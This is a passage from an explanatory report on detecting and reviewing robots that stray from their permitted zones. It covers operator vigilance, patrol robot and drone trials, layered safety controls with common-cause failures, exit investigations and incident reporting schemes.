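A camera with detection software can raise an alarm by itself, but it will also react to foxes, shadows and plastic bags. If the yard has one real exit a year and one false alarm a day, only one alarm in 366 is real, even if the software never misses an exit.

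An operator who has dismissed the last hundred alarms as false has good reason to expect the next one to be false too. Something similar happened in San Bernardino, where the robots found unsecured gates 13 times. At the 90-day review, it emerged that Asylon had stopped contacting the yard about gates that staff repeatedly left unlocked, and the researchers had to repeat that every incident required a call. Network security has the same problem on a larger scale. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* explains that analysts there work through long lists of mostly false alerts.

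Quick checks make false alarms easier to tolerate. If an alarm goes off every day, a 10-minute walk to the gate each time takes 61 hours a year, while a two-minute look through a camera takes 12. Staged exits also help. If staff send a robot out once a month without telling the operator, about one alarm in 29 is worth acting on, and staff learn how often the operator responds.

Staged exits also show whether a camera works when there have been no real exits to detect. In Dublin, Ohio, a security robot patrolled a public car park for almost ten months without detecting a crime or raising an alert, and the city ended the trial in May 2026, according to Excélsior's *Despiden a robot de tránsito que patrulló 10 meses*. The authorities decided that they could not objectively demonstrate a deterrent effect. At an average of one exit a year, a ten-month trial of an exit detector would have a 43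 per cent chance of including no exits.

### Watching a screen

If no software raises an alarm, a person has to notice the exit on a screen, and people get worse at this kind of task within minutes. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the laboratory research to Mackworth's 1948 studies, in which people became less likely to detect brief targets the longer they watched.

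Vigilance typically starts to decline within 15 minutes, and in as little as eight when the task is demanding, according to *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense*. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which detection fell by 15 per cent over 30 minutes of a monotonous task, and names security staff watching cameras among the people affected. Training does not seem to prevent this decline. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* reports significant drops in vigilance among highly trained lifeguards within 10 minutes of continuous monitoring, whatever their experience.

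People miss rare targets more often than frequent ones and respond to them more slowly, and the difference grows with time on the task, according to *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*. One exit a year is far rarer than any target in an ordinary laboratory session. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* describes how even professional controllers become less alert when traffic is light and respond more slowly when automation handles the routine work.

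Little of this research used footage of robots, so the figures may not carry over exactly. Laboratory targets often appear only briefly, while a robot standing in a road stays in view for minutes. But a laboratory participant watches only one screen and knows that a target will come.

Klein and Feltmate also distinguish two reasons why detections fall. The watcher may lose sensitivity, becoming worse at telling a target from the background, as when a tired guard no longer sees the robot on the road. Or the watcher may shift the criterion and report only what seems more certain, as when a guard sees the robot but assumes it has permission. Breaks and shorter shifts are more likely to help the first guard, while a fixed rule about which exits to report is more likely to help the second.

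### The robot dog that caught an employee

Asylon's service relies on people watching the video. *Lessons Learned from Letting the DroneDogs Out*, published by ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that Asylon's DroneDogs average 300 to 350 missions a day, all run from a centre near Philadelphia. If each mission lasts 25 minutes, as a typical patrol did in San Bernardino, about six people have to be watching at any moment.

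The company still worked this way in 2026. In ABC15's *Meet the “DroneDog”*, an Asylon vice-president said that robots follow pre-programmed routes on patrol but that a person takes over when there is an alert. A person always monitors the patrol. Asylon's ground robots and drones have together completed more than 250,000 missions by the company's own count, according to Equipment World's *DroneDog Security Robot Patrols Your Jobsites So You Don’t Have To*.

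A patrol robot can help prevent a theft when an operator is watching its camera feed. On 24 December 2023, a DroneDog at a Californian utility yard found a woman who had cut through the fence. She threw rocks at the robot and tried to push it over while the operator alerted the guards on site. She had tried to take copper cable but fled without it. This account comes from an Asylon co-founder.

Delshad Sisi and Linke tested the arrangement with a staged break-in on 22 August 2024, after warning the highway patrol to expect a call. A yard attendant played the intruder, starting at 9 p.m. Asylon's operators skipped the 9 p.m. patrol, so he waited inside the yard for more than 45 minutes. When a robot came out, he opened and closed toolboxes on a truck to attract attention, and the operator followed him for 10 minutes. He was wearing a badge and did not hide, so Asylon's team took him for an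 employee and sent an email instead of calling the highway patrol.

Asylon's operator was right that the man was an employee, but might well have treated a thief with a badge on his belt the same way. The instructions had let operators judge who was an intruder. The researchers then changed them so that anybody in the yard after 8 p.m. counts as one. Like the remote operator in Los Angeles who drove past police tape, Asylon's operator could see enough to decide correctly but made the wrong decision. The yard in the example can avoid this mistake by setting a stricter rule from the start, under which any robot outside the gate without a live permission has made an excursion, however purposeful it looks.

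This test seems to have been presented as a success. On 16 October 2025, Dara Wheeler, Caltrans's acting chief data and AI officer, told state transport commissioners that the robot dog "actually caught somebody". Hoodline's *Caltrans Robo-Dog Signals Alert but Footage Shows No Crime* (2025), drawing on The Sacramento Bee, reports that a Caltrans spokesperson later said the clip showed a person with a badge looking through the yard's gates, and that no crime had occurred. According to Caltrans's report, which Hoodline also cites, the person went into trucks and toolboxes but did not appear to damage or take anything.

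That detail matches Asylon's email about the staged intruder. The robots caught no thief in the six months. Besides the staged intruder, Delshad Sisi and Linke list only two suspicious people: an employee who came in early, and somebody outside the fence who stared at the robot and walked away.

They may still have deterred some intrusions. Caltrans (2025) reports consistent break-ins before the trial and no intrusions during it, and wanted further testing. Caltrans' *Extended Evaluation and Testing of Mobile Robot Guard Teams for Security* (2026) describes a new study of mobile camera systems, planned to run until May 2028. However, a visible camera won't deter a robot that strays because its position estimate is wrong. For containment, the trial's most useful findings were probably the 13 unsecured gates and the ten reports of damaged fence, because a robot could leave through either.

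### Twenty robots to one operator

Delivery companies can't afford one watcher per robot. In Seoul, one remote operator now oversees more than 20 Dilly robots, up from two or three when the service began, and the robots cover 99.2 per cent of their distance without human intervention. Both figures come from a 2 December 2026 announcement by Woowa Brothers, which has an interest in the result. The Korea Times' *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (2026) and the Seoul daily 세계일보's *배민 배달로봇 ‘딜리’ 상용화 2년…99.2% 스스로 달린다* both repeat the announcement, so they don't independently confirm the figures.

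The 99.2 per cent figure measures distance, although the first headline refers to journeys. On a two-kilometre trip, the other 0.8 per cent is 16 metres, about the width of a road. A fleet could need help at one crossing on every trip and still reach 99.2 per cent. Woowa Brothers also reports that interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of the initial level, but the newspapers don't give the number. In August the company had used a different measure, reporting that 99 per cent of services ran without human intervention. Both percentages can be true only if operators drove most of the way on the few trips that needed them.

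The ratio grew because the work changed. Operators used to watch their two or three robots constantly, and now the system sends them only the situations that need action. Given the research on attention, this is probably an improvement, since nobody can watch 20 feeds for a 14-hour service day. But it moves the job of noticing from the person to the software, which may not flag an exit caused by a wrong position estimate. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes another problem: when automation that rarely fails does fail, the people supervising it have trouble understanding what went wrong and deciding what to do.

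A ratio of 20 robots to one person therefore suggests that one person can handle the exits that a separate detector reports, if the exits don't happen at the same time. It is not evidence that one person can notice an exit among 20 robots.

### Several drones over one field

A group of drones can watch an area more thoroughly than one drone that comes and goes. Boldrer, Krátký and Saska (2025), in *Aerial Robots Persistent Monitoring and Target Detection*, flew five, seven and eleven drones over a plot 40 metres square. All the drones in a group follow the same looping path, which crosses the plot many times, and they spread out evenly along it. Each drone exchanges its place on the loop with two others and adjusts its speed by this rule:

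speed along the loop = ω − K × [sin(θ₁ − θ) + sin(θ₂ − θ)]

Here θ is the drone's position on the loop, as an angle, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the positions of its two neighbours. ω is the common cruising speed, and K sets how strongly the drones react. If a neighbour is just ahead, its sine is positive and the drone slows down. If one is just behind, the drone speeds up, so the drones spread out.

Once they are evenly spaced, the drones form a moving chain that sweeps the plot. Boldrer and colleagues proved that, with N drones over a plot whose sides are 2A and 2B, the chain has no gaps if each drone's viewing radius is at least sin(π/N) × √(A² + B²). Drones moving round their loop at angular rate ω then find any target, moving or still, within 2π/(ωN) seconds. The seven drones need a radius of 12.3 metres and take at most 30 seconds. The eleven, which moved round their loop at half the rate, need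 a radius of 8 metres and take at most 38 seconds.

The method worked despite some failures in flight. In the eleven-drone flight, a communication delay left one drone stuck for a few seconds and opened a gap wider than the limit, but the group recovered. In the five-drone flight, three drones dropped out one after another, and each time the neighbours kept their spacing by calculating with an imaginary drone in its place.

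Boldrer and colleagues calculated the coverage in these flights from the drones' positions and an assumed viewing radius. They report no target filmed by a drone, so the flights did not test detection. They included targets only in a simulation, where 50 drones found 1,000 moving targets in 1.3 seconds on average. The simulation's settings imply that its drones flew at up to about 200 metres per second, while the real drones reached about three.

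The method also covers only the area inside its rectangle. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second can cross a 40-metre plot in 27 seconds and leave before the worst-case detection time, and none of the drones would break formation to follow it. By the same formula, a 200-metre square would need 37 drones with the same viewing radius as the original seven. The approach might suit a small area around a gate for an hour or two, but somebody would have to keep recharging the drones.

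### An AI agent that follows a person

Following a target is a separate skill, and AI models have recently come close to it. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes a 2026 test with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents. Models had to write software that made a small drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs scored the software on five sub-tasks in a benchmark called Drone-Bench.

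| Sub-task | What the software has to do | Best result by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct | Turn videos of the office into a 3D model and an obstacle map | About 47% of the baseline |
| Localize | Find the drone's place on the map from its camera picture | Baseline reached |
| Navigate | Plan a path between rooms and fly it | Baseline reached |
| Detect | Find the person from a reference photo of their face | Baseline reached |
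| Follow | Keep the person centred and at a steady distance | Baseline reached |

Andon Labs' own staff, who are AI experts but not full-time roboticists, set the baseline with the help of coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best of the 15 models from three developers. Its best runs reached the baseline on four of the five sub-tasks, but its average run reached it on only three. Anthropic has an interest in the ranking, but Andon Labs ran the evaluations and did not give Anthropic access to the benchmark.

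On a real drone, Fable 5's software detected and followed the person noticeably better than the baseline did, but it could not navigate between rooms. Errors in the reconstructed map caused errors in localisation and navigation, and the drone flew into a wall that the software had misidentified as a doorway. Newer models have come out since, and scores had been rising quickly, so current models may already be able to navigate between rooms.

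The good results on the last two sub-tasks are encouraging for following a robot. A robot is in some ways an easier target than a person, since its owner can paint a large marker on its back and no face has to be visible. Outdoors, the drone can use satellite positioning and may not need to reconstruct a building. But Andon Labs tested only slow flight in a single office with few people, so the results may not hold on a street with trees, traffic and several identical delivery robots.

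None of the incident reports, trials or company accounts in these sections describes a drone noticing that a ground robot had left its zone. Passers-by found the robot in Perm, and workers on foot spotted the Australian drill rig. A drone may have detected an exit in an unpublished case, but for now the evidence that drones can do this comes from calculations and from tests with other targets.

### The drone's own exits, and the people it films

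A drone can also leave its zone. If it makes a five-minute flight every 20 minutes, it flies about 2,190 hours a year. The lowest containment level in the drone rules allows up to one exit per 1,000 flight hours. At that limit, the drone could leave its zone about twice a year, more often than the robot it was bought to watch. At the rate DJI reports for its drones, it would leave about once in 26 years. If the drone flies only when an alarm sounds, once a day, its flights total about 30 hours a year, so even at the limit it would leave its zone about once in 33 years.

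The drone also films whoever is below. *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (Ortiz, 2026) describes an intense backlash against the drones that Californian police send to emergency calls, mainly over warrantless surveillance. A yard drone has a narrower purpose, but neighbours can't tell that from the ground. Software that can follow a robot can often follow a person too.

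The law may limit a camera to one purpose. *9차선 건넌 배달로봇, 현관 문턱은 못 넘었다* (김, 2026) reports that South Korea changed its rules in 2023 to let robots film pedestrians' faces for the purpose of driving. That permission does not clearly cover a camera that watches for stray robots. An industry source told the same reporter that complaints from a few people who dislike robots in their private space could be enough to force the robots out.

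The patrol drone would record six hours of video a day, much of it showing the road and the neighbours. The alarm drone would record five minutes, and a fixed camera can be pointed only at the gateway.

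## How do the controls work together, and who reviews an exit?

With a camera at the gate, the example yard has seven controls against a stray robot. They take effect roughly in the order below, and each relies on particular equipment or people.

| Control | What it does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | Keeps the robot in unless it has a live permission | The latch, the permission record and whoever last used the gate |
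| Virtual fence | Makes the robot stop before the line | The robot's position estimate and map |
| Position alarm | Alerts the control room when the robot reports a position outside the zone | The same position estimate and map, the radio link and an operator |
| Camera | Shows a robot outside the gate, whatever position it reports | A clear view, power, and software or a person to examine the picture |
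| Stop | Halts the robot outside | Brakes, and either the radio link or the robot's own timer |
| Recovery | Takes the robot off the road | A technician with a van, and a tracker |
| Review | Establishes how the robot got out | Logs, video and someone with time to compare them |

The gate and the virtual fence prevent exits, while the alarm and the camera only report them. The later controls depend on these reports, so the number of unnoticed exits per year is a useful measure of how well the controls work together.

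### Ten attempts a year

Suppose that the robot heads across the boundary without permission ten times a year. (All the figures in this calculation are illustrative.) The gate and the chain-link stop 90 per cent of these attempts. The virtual fence stops 95 per cent of the attempts that get past the gate, and the alarm catches 95 per cent of the exits that still happen. Multiplying the shares that get through gives the number of unnoticed exits:

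10 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 a year

That is one every 400 years. But the multiplication is valid only if the controls fail independently. In this yard, a failure of the virtual fence makes a failure of the alarm more likely, because both use the robot's position estimate.

Suppose that two of the ten attempts come from an error in that estimate. The robot drives towards the road while its software places it in the middle of the yard, so neither the virtual fence nor the alarm reacts. Only the gate is left, and it lets through one attempt in ten:

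2 × 0.1 = 0.2 a year

The other eight attempts add 0.002. The yard now has about one unnoticed exit every five years, 80 times as many as in the first calculation.

| Events per year | Independent failures | Two attempts from a position error | Position errors, with a camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Past the gate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Past the virtual fence too (exits) | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
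| Missed by the alarm | 0.0025 | 0.202 | 0.202 |
| Missed by the camera too | No camera | No camera | 0.04 |

This is a common-cause failure. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) describes one in the DC-10 airliner, whose three redundant hydraulic lines all ran through the same part of the fuselage. An accident that destroyed that part left the aircraft with no hydraulics.

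Improving the alarm would barely help the yard. Even a perfect alarm would leave 0.2 unnoticed exits a year, because it can't react to an exit that the position estimate doesn't show. A camera that catches only 80 per cent of exits, but without using the robot's position estimate, cuts the figure to 0.04, or one every 25 years. If the failures were independent, the same camera would reduce unnoticed exits from one in 400 years to one in 2,000, and it would be hard to justify buying it.

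Even if position errors caused only one attempt in a hundred, rather than two in ten, the yard would still have about 0.0125 unnoticed exits a year, five times the independent figure.

The camera reduces the share of exits that go unnoticed from 84 per cent to 17 per cent, but the yard still has an exit about once every four years, with or without it. Reducing the number of exits would require another barrier that does not depend on the position estimate. The light beams in the gateway, which the calculation leaves out, could serve as one, but only for exits through the gate.

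The camera can easily stop being an independent check. If the operator checks the camera only after a position alarm, the camera misses every exit the alarm misses. If the camera and the gate controller share a power supply, one power cut disables both. Weather is harder to design around, because fog that hides the robot from the camera may also disrupt the robot's laser scanner and cause the position error. If the camera caught only 40 per cent of the exits that position errors cause, the yard would have about 0.12 unnoticed exits a year, or one every eight years.

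A site can look for shared faults by listing what each control relies on, as in the table of controls, and marking anything that appears more than once. The virtual fence and the position alarm both rely on the map, so a wrongly drawn boundary, like the Australian drill rig's, would defeat both.

### The case against more layers

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could increase the risks the guards were there to reduce. Norman summarises three mechanisms from the paper: common-mode failure, also called common-cause failure; shirking, in which each person checks less carefully because others are checking too; and overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected.

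Shirking may help to explain the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently had switches installed upside down. More than 100 people took part in its reviews, and Norman suspects that the large number was part of the reason nobody found the mistake. That is a guess about one case, but something similar could easily happen in the yard if the gate, the alarm and the camera each have an operator who assumes that the others would notice an exit.

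A mining incident is a likely example of overcompensation. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, describe a light vehicle that drove through a junction less than ten metres from a turning driverless truck. The truck had braked and stopped. The light vehicle's driver did not stop, call a mayday or report the event, and the mine learned of it from replays. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think the driver more likely trusted the truck to stop than failed to notice it.

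Overcompensation could cancel the whole benefit of the camera. If staff relax once it is running and leave the gate open more often, the gate might stop 50 per cent of attempts instead of 90. Five times as many attempts would then get past it, and unnoticed exits would rise from 0.04 a year back to 0.2. Total exits would rise from one every four years to more than one a year.

Norman adds a fourth mechanism, in which dedicated workers defeat security that gets in the way of their work, for instance by propping a locked door open with a waste basket. Norman argues that more training won't solve this, because the problem occurs among the best and most motivated staff. Every control that can halt the robot adds to the temptation to bypass security. If each control needlessly halts one trip in a hundred, one control causes about seven needless stops in the robot's 730 trips a year, and five cause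 about 36.

The evidence for these mechanisms is mostly argument and anecdote. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a generic security system while adding guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that a mechanism would produce the effect, but not how often it does so at real sites, let alone at sites with robots.

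Cost is a simpler objection, which the layered calculation helps to answer. Suppose a camera costs $2,000 a year to run. With the position errors, it reduces unnoticed exits by about 0.16 a year, at a cost of roughly $12,000 for each one avoided. With independent failures, it would reduce them by 0.002 a year, at a cost of $1 million each.

These objections apply strongly to controls that share a fault or interrupt work, but much less to a control that does neither. A camera used only for monitoring can't halt the robot, although its false alarms take up an operator's time. Staff also have no reason to defeat it, unless they object to being filmed.

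The same reasoning can justify removing a control. With the camera in place, dropping the position alarm would raise unnoticed exits only from 0.040 to 0.048 a year. The yard should probably keep the alarm, because it costs almost nothing and still works in fog. A second alarm based on the same position estimate would add needless stops and almost no protection.

### Reviewing an exit

Suppose the camera software raises an alarm. The operator sees the robot in the road, but the control room's map shows it at the third tank.

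Once the robot is off the road, someone has to secure the evidence before anyone restarts the robot, because a restart may overwrite the logs and reset the position estimate. Western Australian workplaces already have a similar formal duty. After a death, a serious injury or a dangerous incident, the site must stay undisturbed until an inspector arrives or gives other directions, according to WorkSafe Western Australia's *Incident notification* (2023). There are exceptions for helping an injured person and making the site safe, so a robot could still be moved out of traffic.

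The reviewer then compares the robot's log with the gate log and the video, but their clocks have to agree first. If the robot's clock is 40 seconds off, its log may place it 48 metres from where the camera shows it, which looks like a position error even if the robot's position estimate was perfect.

| Robot's log | Gate log | Video | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the tanks | Passage with a live permission | Robot at the tanks | Authorised exit |
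| Outside | No passage | Robot in the yard | False alarm from a jump in the position estimate |
| In the yard | Passage without a permission | Robot outside | Containment failure through the gate, with a position error |
| In the yard | No passage | Robot outside | Containment failure through the fence, with a position error |
| At the tanks | Passage with a live permission | Robot in the road | Containment failure after an authorised exit |

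The 10:20 alarm matches the last row. The gate log and the robot's log contain nothing unusual, so without the video the trip would have been recorded as a normal inspection.

The reviewer should decide whether the robot left its operating zone before deciding whether the controls were meant to prevent it. The reviewer also records who noticed the exit and how long that took. The file should include attempts that the virtual fence stopped, because otherwise staff can't tell whether the site has ten attempts a year or a hundred.

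Finding the cause of an exit means explaining why each control failed, including those that reacted too late. The obvious explanation is often wrong. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe a driverless truck that mounted a windrow, the bank of earth beside a haul road, with a technician in the cab. The technician had apparently switched the truck to manual mode by accident 15 seconds earlier, though the incident looked like a navigation fault. A log of positions alone would not have shown this, so the robot's log should also include its mode, commands, and software and map versions.

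A robot can get out even when every part works. In July 2017 a driverless truck going down a curved ramp at 47 km/h lost traction, left its programmed path and slid into a windrow. The initial investigation indicated that somebody had put too much water on the ramp, and the engineering analysis concluded that the truck had operated as designed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues note that emergency braking during a slide may not be the best response. A review that stopped at "operated as designed" would miss both the excess water and the braking rule.

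After an unauthorised exit, the robot should lose its gate privilege until the cause is known, and so should any other robot with the same software and map. Once the reviewer knows more, a narrower privilege may be enough, such as daylight trips with an escort. In its code for driverless mining machines, Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum similarly suggests considering restricted operating modes after certain non-critical events.

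A few clean runs are not enough to show that a fix works. If the fault let the robot out on one run in 20, there is a 60 per cent chance that ten test runs would all go well with the fault still present, and it would take 59 clean runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Recreating the fault is usually quicker. A technician can deliberately shift the robot's position estimate by five metres, walk beside the robot with a hand near the stop button, and check whether the new safeguard reacts. Under the Western Australian code, acceptance tests should be traceable to the system's version, since a later update can bring a fault back. The code also lists a non-standard response during testing among the events that a mine may have to report.

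The code makes the mine operator responsible for investigating, in consultation with the company that built the system and with the regulator. For the yard, that would mean the site and the robot's manufacturer, which may be the only one able to read some of the logs. Both have a stake in what the review finds. After two driverless trucks collided at a mine in February 2019, the company's chief executive told a newspaper that no failure of the autonomous system was to blame. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think there was some failure, involving a Wi-Fi error between the truck and the control room. The person who approved the trip or drew the boundary should therefore not lead the yard's review. A small site may have to borrow a supervisor from elsewhere.

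### Checking the trips that went well

A review that starts from alarms covers only the exits that triggered one. The mine in Western Australia learned about the light vehicle only because somebody watched the replays, and only a similar check would uncover a robot that leaves with a valid permission, strays towards the road and returns on time. An old test permission that nobody deleted, or a gate that took three minutes to close, can also go unnoticed during authorised trips.

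Each week, the yard could pick one of its 14 trips at random, watch the video and compare it with the permission record. If a fault affects 5 per cent of trips, a year of such checks has a 93 per cent chance of including at least one faulty trip. If it affects 1 per cent, the chance is only 41 per cent. At 20 minutes a check, the work takes about 17 hours a year. The choice has to be random, because a reviewer who picks convenient trips will tend to pick daytime trips in good weather.

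An operator with many yards can also estimate how many exits nobody noticed. Suppose that in one year the position alarms caught 40 exits and the cameras caught 40, with 32 exits on both lists. The cameras caught 80 per cent of the exits that the alarms caught, so they probably caught about 80 per cent of all exits, which puts the total at about 50. The two lists together contain 48 different exits, which leaves about two that nobody noticed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and checking how many of the next catch have marks. The estimate remains valid when position errors cause the alarm to miss exits, provided the cameras catch those exits as often as the others.

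### Who outside the site would record it

A robot's owner may be the only one who ever learns of a harmless exit. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. The article's working definition includes near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Existing schemes differ in what they count as an incident.

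| Scheme | What leads to a record | Does it record an exit that harmed nobody? |
|---|---|---|
| Mine incident reports in Western Australia | Loss of control over a machine, or an event that could have caused serious harm | Yes, if it happened at a mine |
| US crash reports for automated vehicles | A collision on a public road | No |
| AI Incident Database | Public reports of harm or near harm | Only if something outside the robot prevented the harm |
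| OECD monitor | News reports of actual or plausible harm | Possibly, as a "hazard" |

The mine rules come closest to requiring a record of every exit. The 2015 code listed a breach of the designated area through a malfunction as reportable. New safety laws replaced the legislation behind the code on 31 March 2022, according to the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Reporting a notifiable incident*, but the current list still covers much the same event. A mine must report when it loses control of a vehicle or other machine, or when one moves unintentionally or fails to stop. The drill rig is a less clear case, because it presumably went where its software allowed. Its exit would probably still count as an incident that could have caused serious harm, which a mine must also report.

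Mines report such events. In several of the published summaries that Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed, a driverless truck slid out of its lane with no other vehicle nearby, and one of these trucks rolled onto its side. The example yard is not a mine, and Western Australia's reporting rules for other workplaces are narrower. They cover deaths, serious injuries and a list of dangerous incidents such as gas escapes and collapsing structures, so a stray inspection robot would not normally have to be reported.

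In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. An event counts as a crash only if there is a physical impact and actual or alleged damage, injury or death. The Waymo taxi that drove through the Denver market hit nobody, so that drive alone would not have required a report. The order also covers only vehicles made primarily for use on public roads, which excludes the inspection robot and probably most pavement robots.

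The crash form does require companies to state whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, the conditions and places its makers designed it for. But this is one of only three items that a company may ask to keep confidential, so the public version of a report may not show whether the car was outside its zone.

In May 2026 NHTSA, whose order then covered 106 companies, decided not to require reports of near misses. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that requiring them would increase the burden on companies. The agency expects about 9,600 reports a year, most taking about two hours, and near misses could multiply that number. This is a reasonable objection to reporting near misses in general, which are hard to define. An exit from the permitted zone is easier to define, and the software could log many exits automatically, though it would miss those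 caused by a wrong position estimate. NHTSA can still learn of harmless events from complaints and the press. It also plans to write the order into permanent regulations, which would give the public another chance to comment.

The AI Incident Database is a public archive that relies on published sources. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines near harm as a chain of events that could readily have caused harm if something independent of the system had not intervened. An event counts if a nearby worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. The yard's robot would qualify if a driver had swerved to avoid it and a newspaper had reported it, but probably not if it had stood on an empty road all night. The database therefore leaves out most exits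 that a robot's own safeguards ended, which are the cases needed to judge how well those safeguards work.

Records can also take time to appear. A train hit a delivery robot in Miami, and the AI Incident Database created its entry 11 weeks later, from two press reports.

The OECD's monitor works faster and with less human judgement. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models sort the AI-related events into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which plausibly could have) and unrelated events. A harmless exit could therefore be recorded as a hazard, but only if a news outlet covered it. Western Australia's summaries of trucks sliding out of their lanes would not be enough on their own.

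A count of exits based on the monitor could be too high or too low. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to become separate events. The Chinese article that gave a new explanation for the Shanghai robot's exit appeared two weeks after the trial, so the monitor could have recorded it as a second exit. The monitor can also merge separate incidents, as in the OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage*, which combines crashes in Chicago and Valence into one record. Its AI-generated text gives failures in the robots' navigation systems as the cause, but Coco attributed a Chicago crash partly to a remote operator's decision.

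None of these schemes publishes operating hours, which are needed to convert counts into rates. NHTSA considered adding total fleet mileage to its crash reports but decided against it, because the order is an early-warning system for defects and was not designed to compare companies' technologies.
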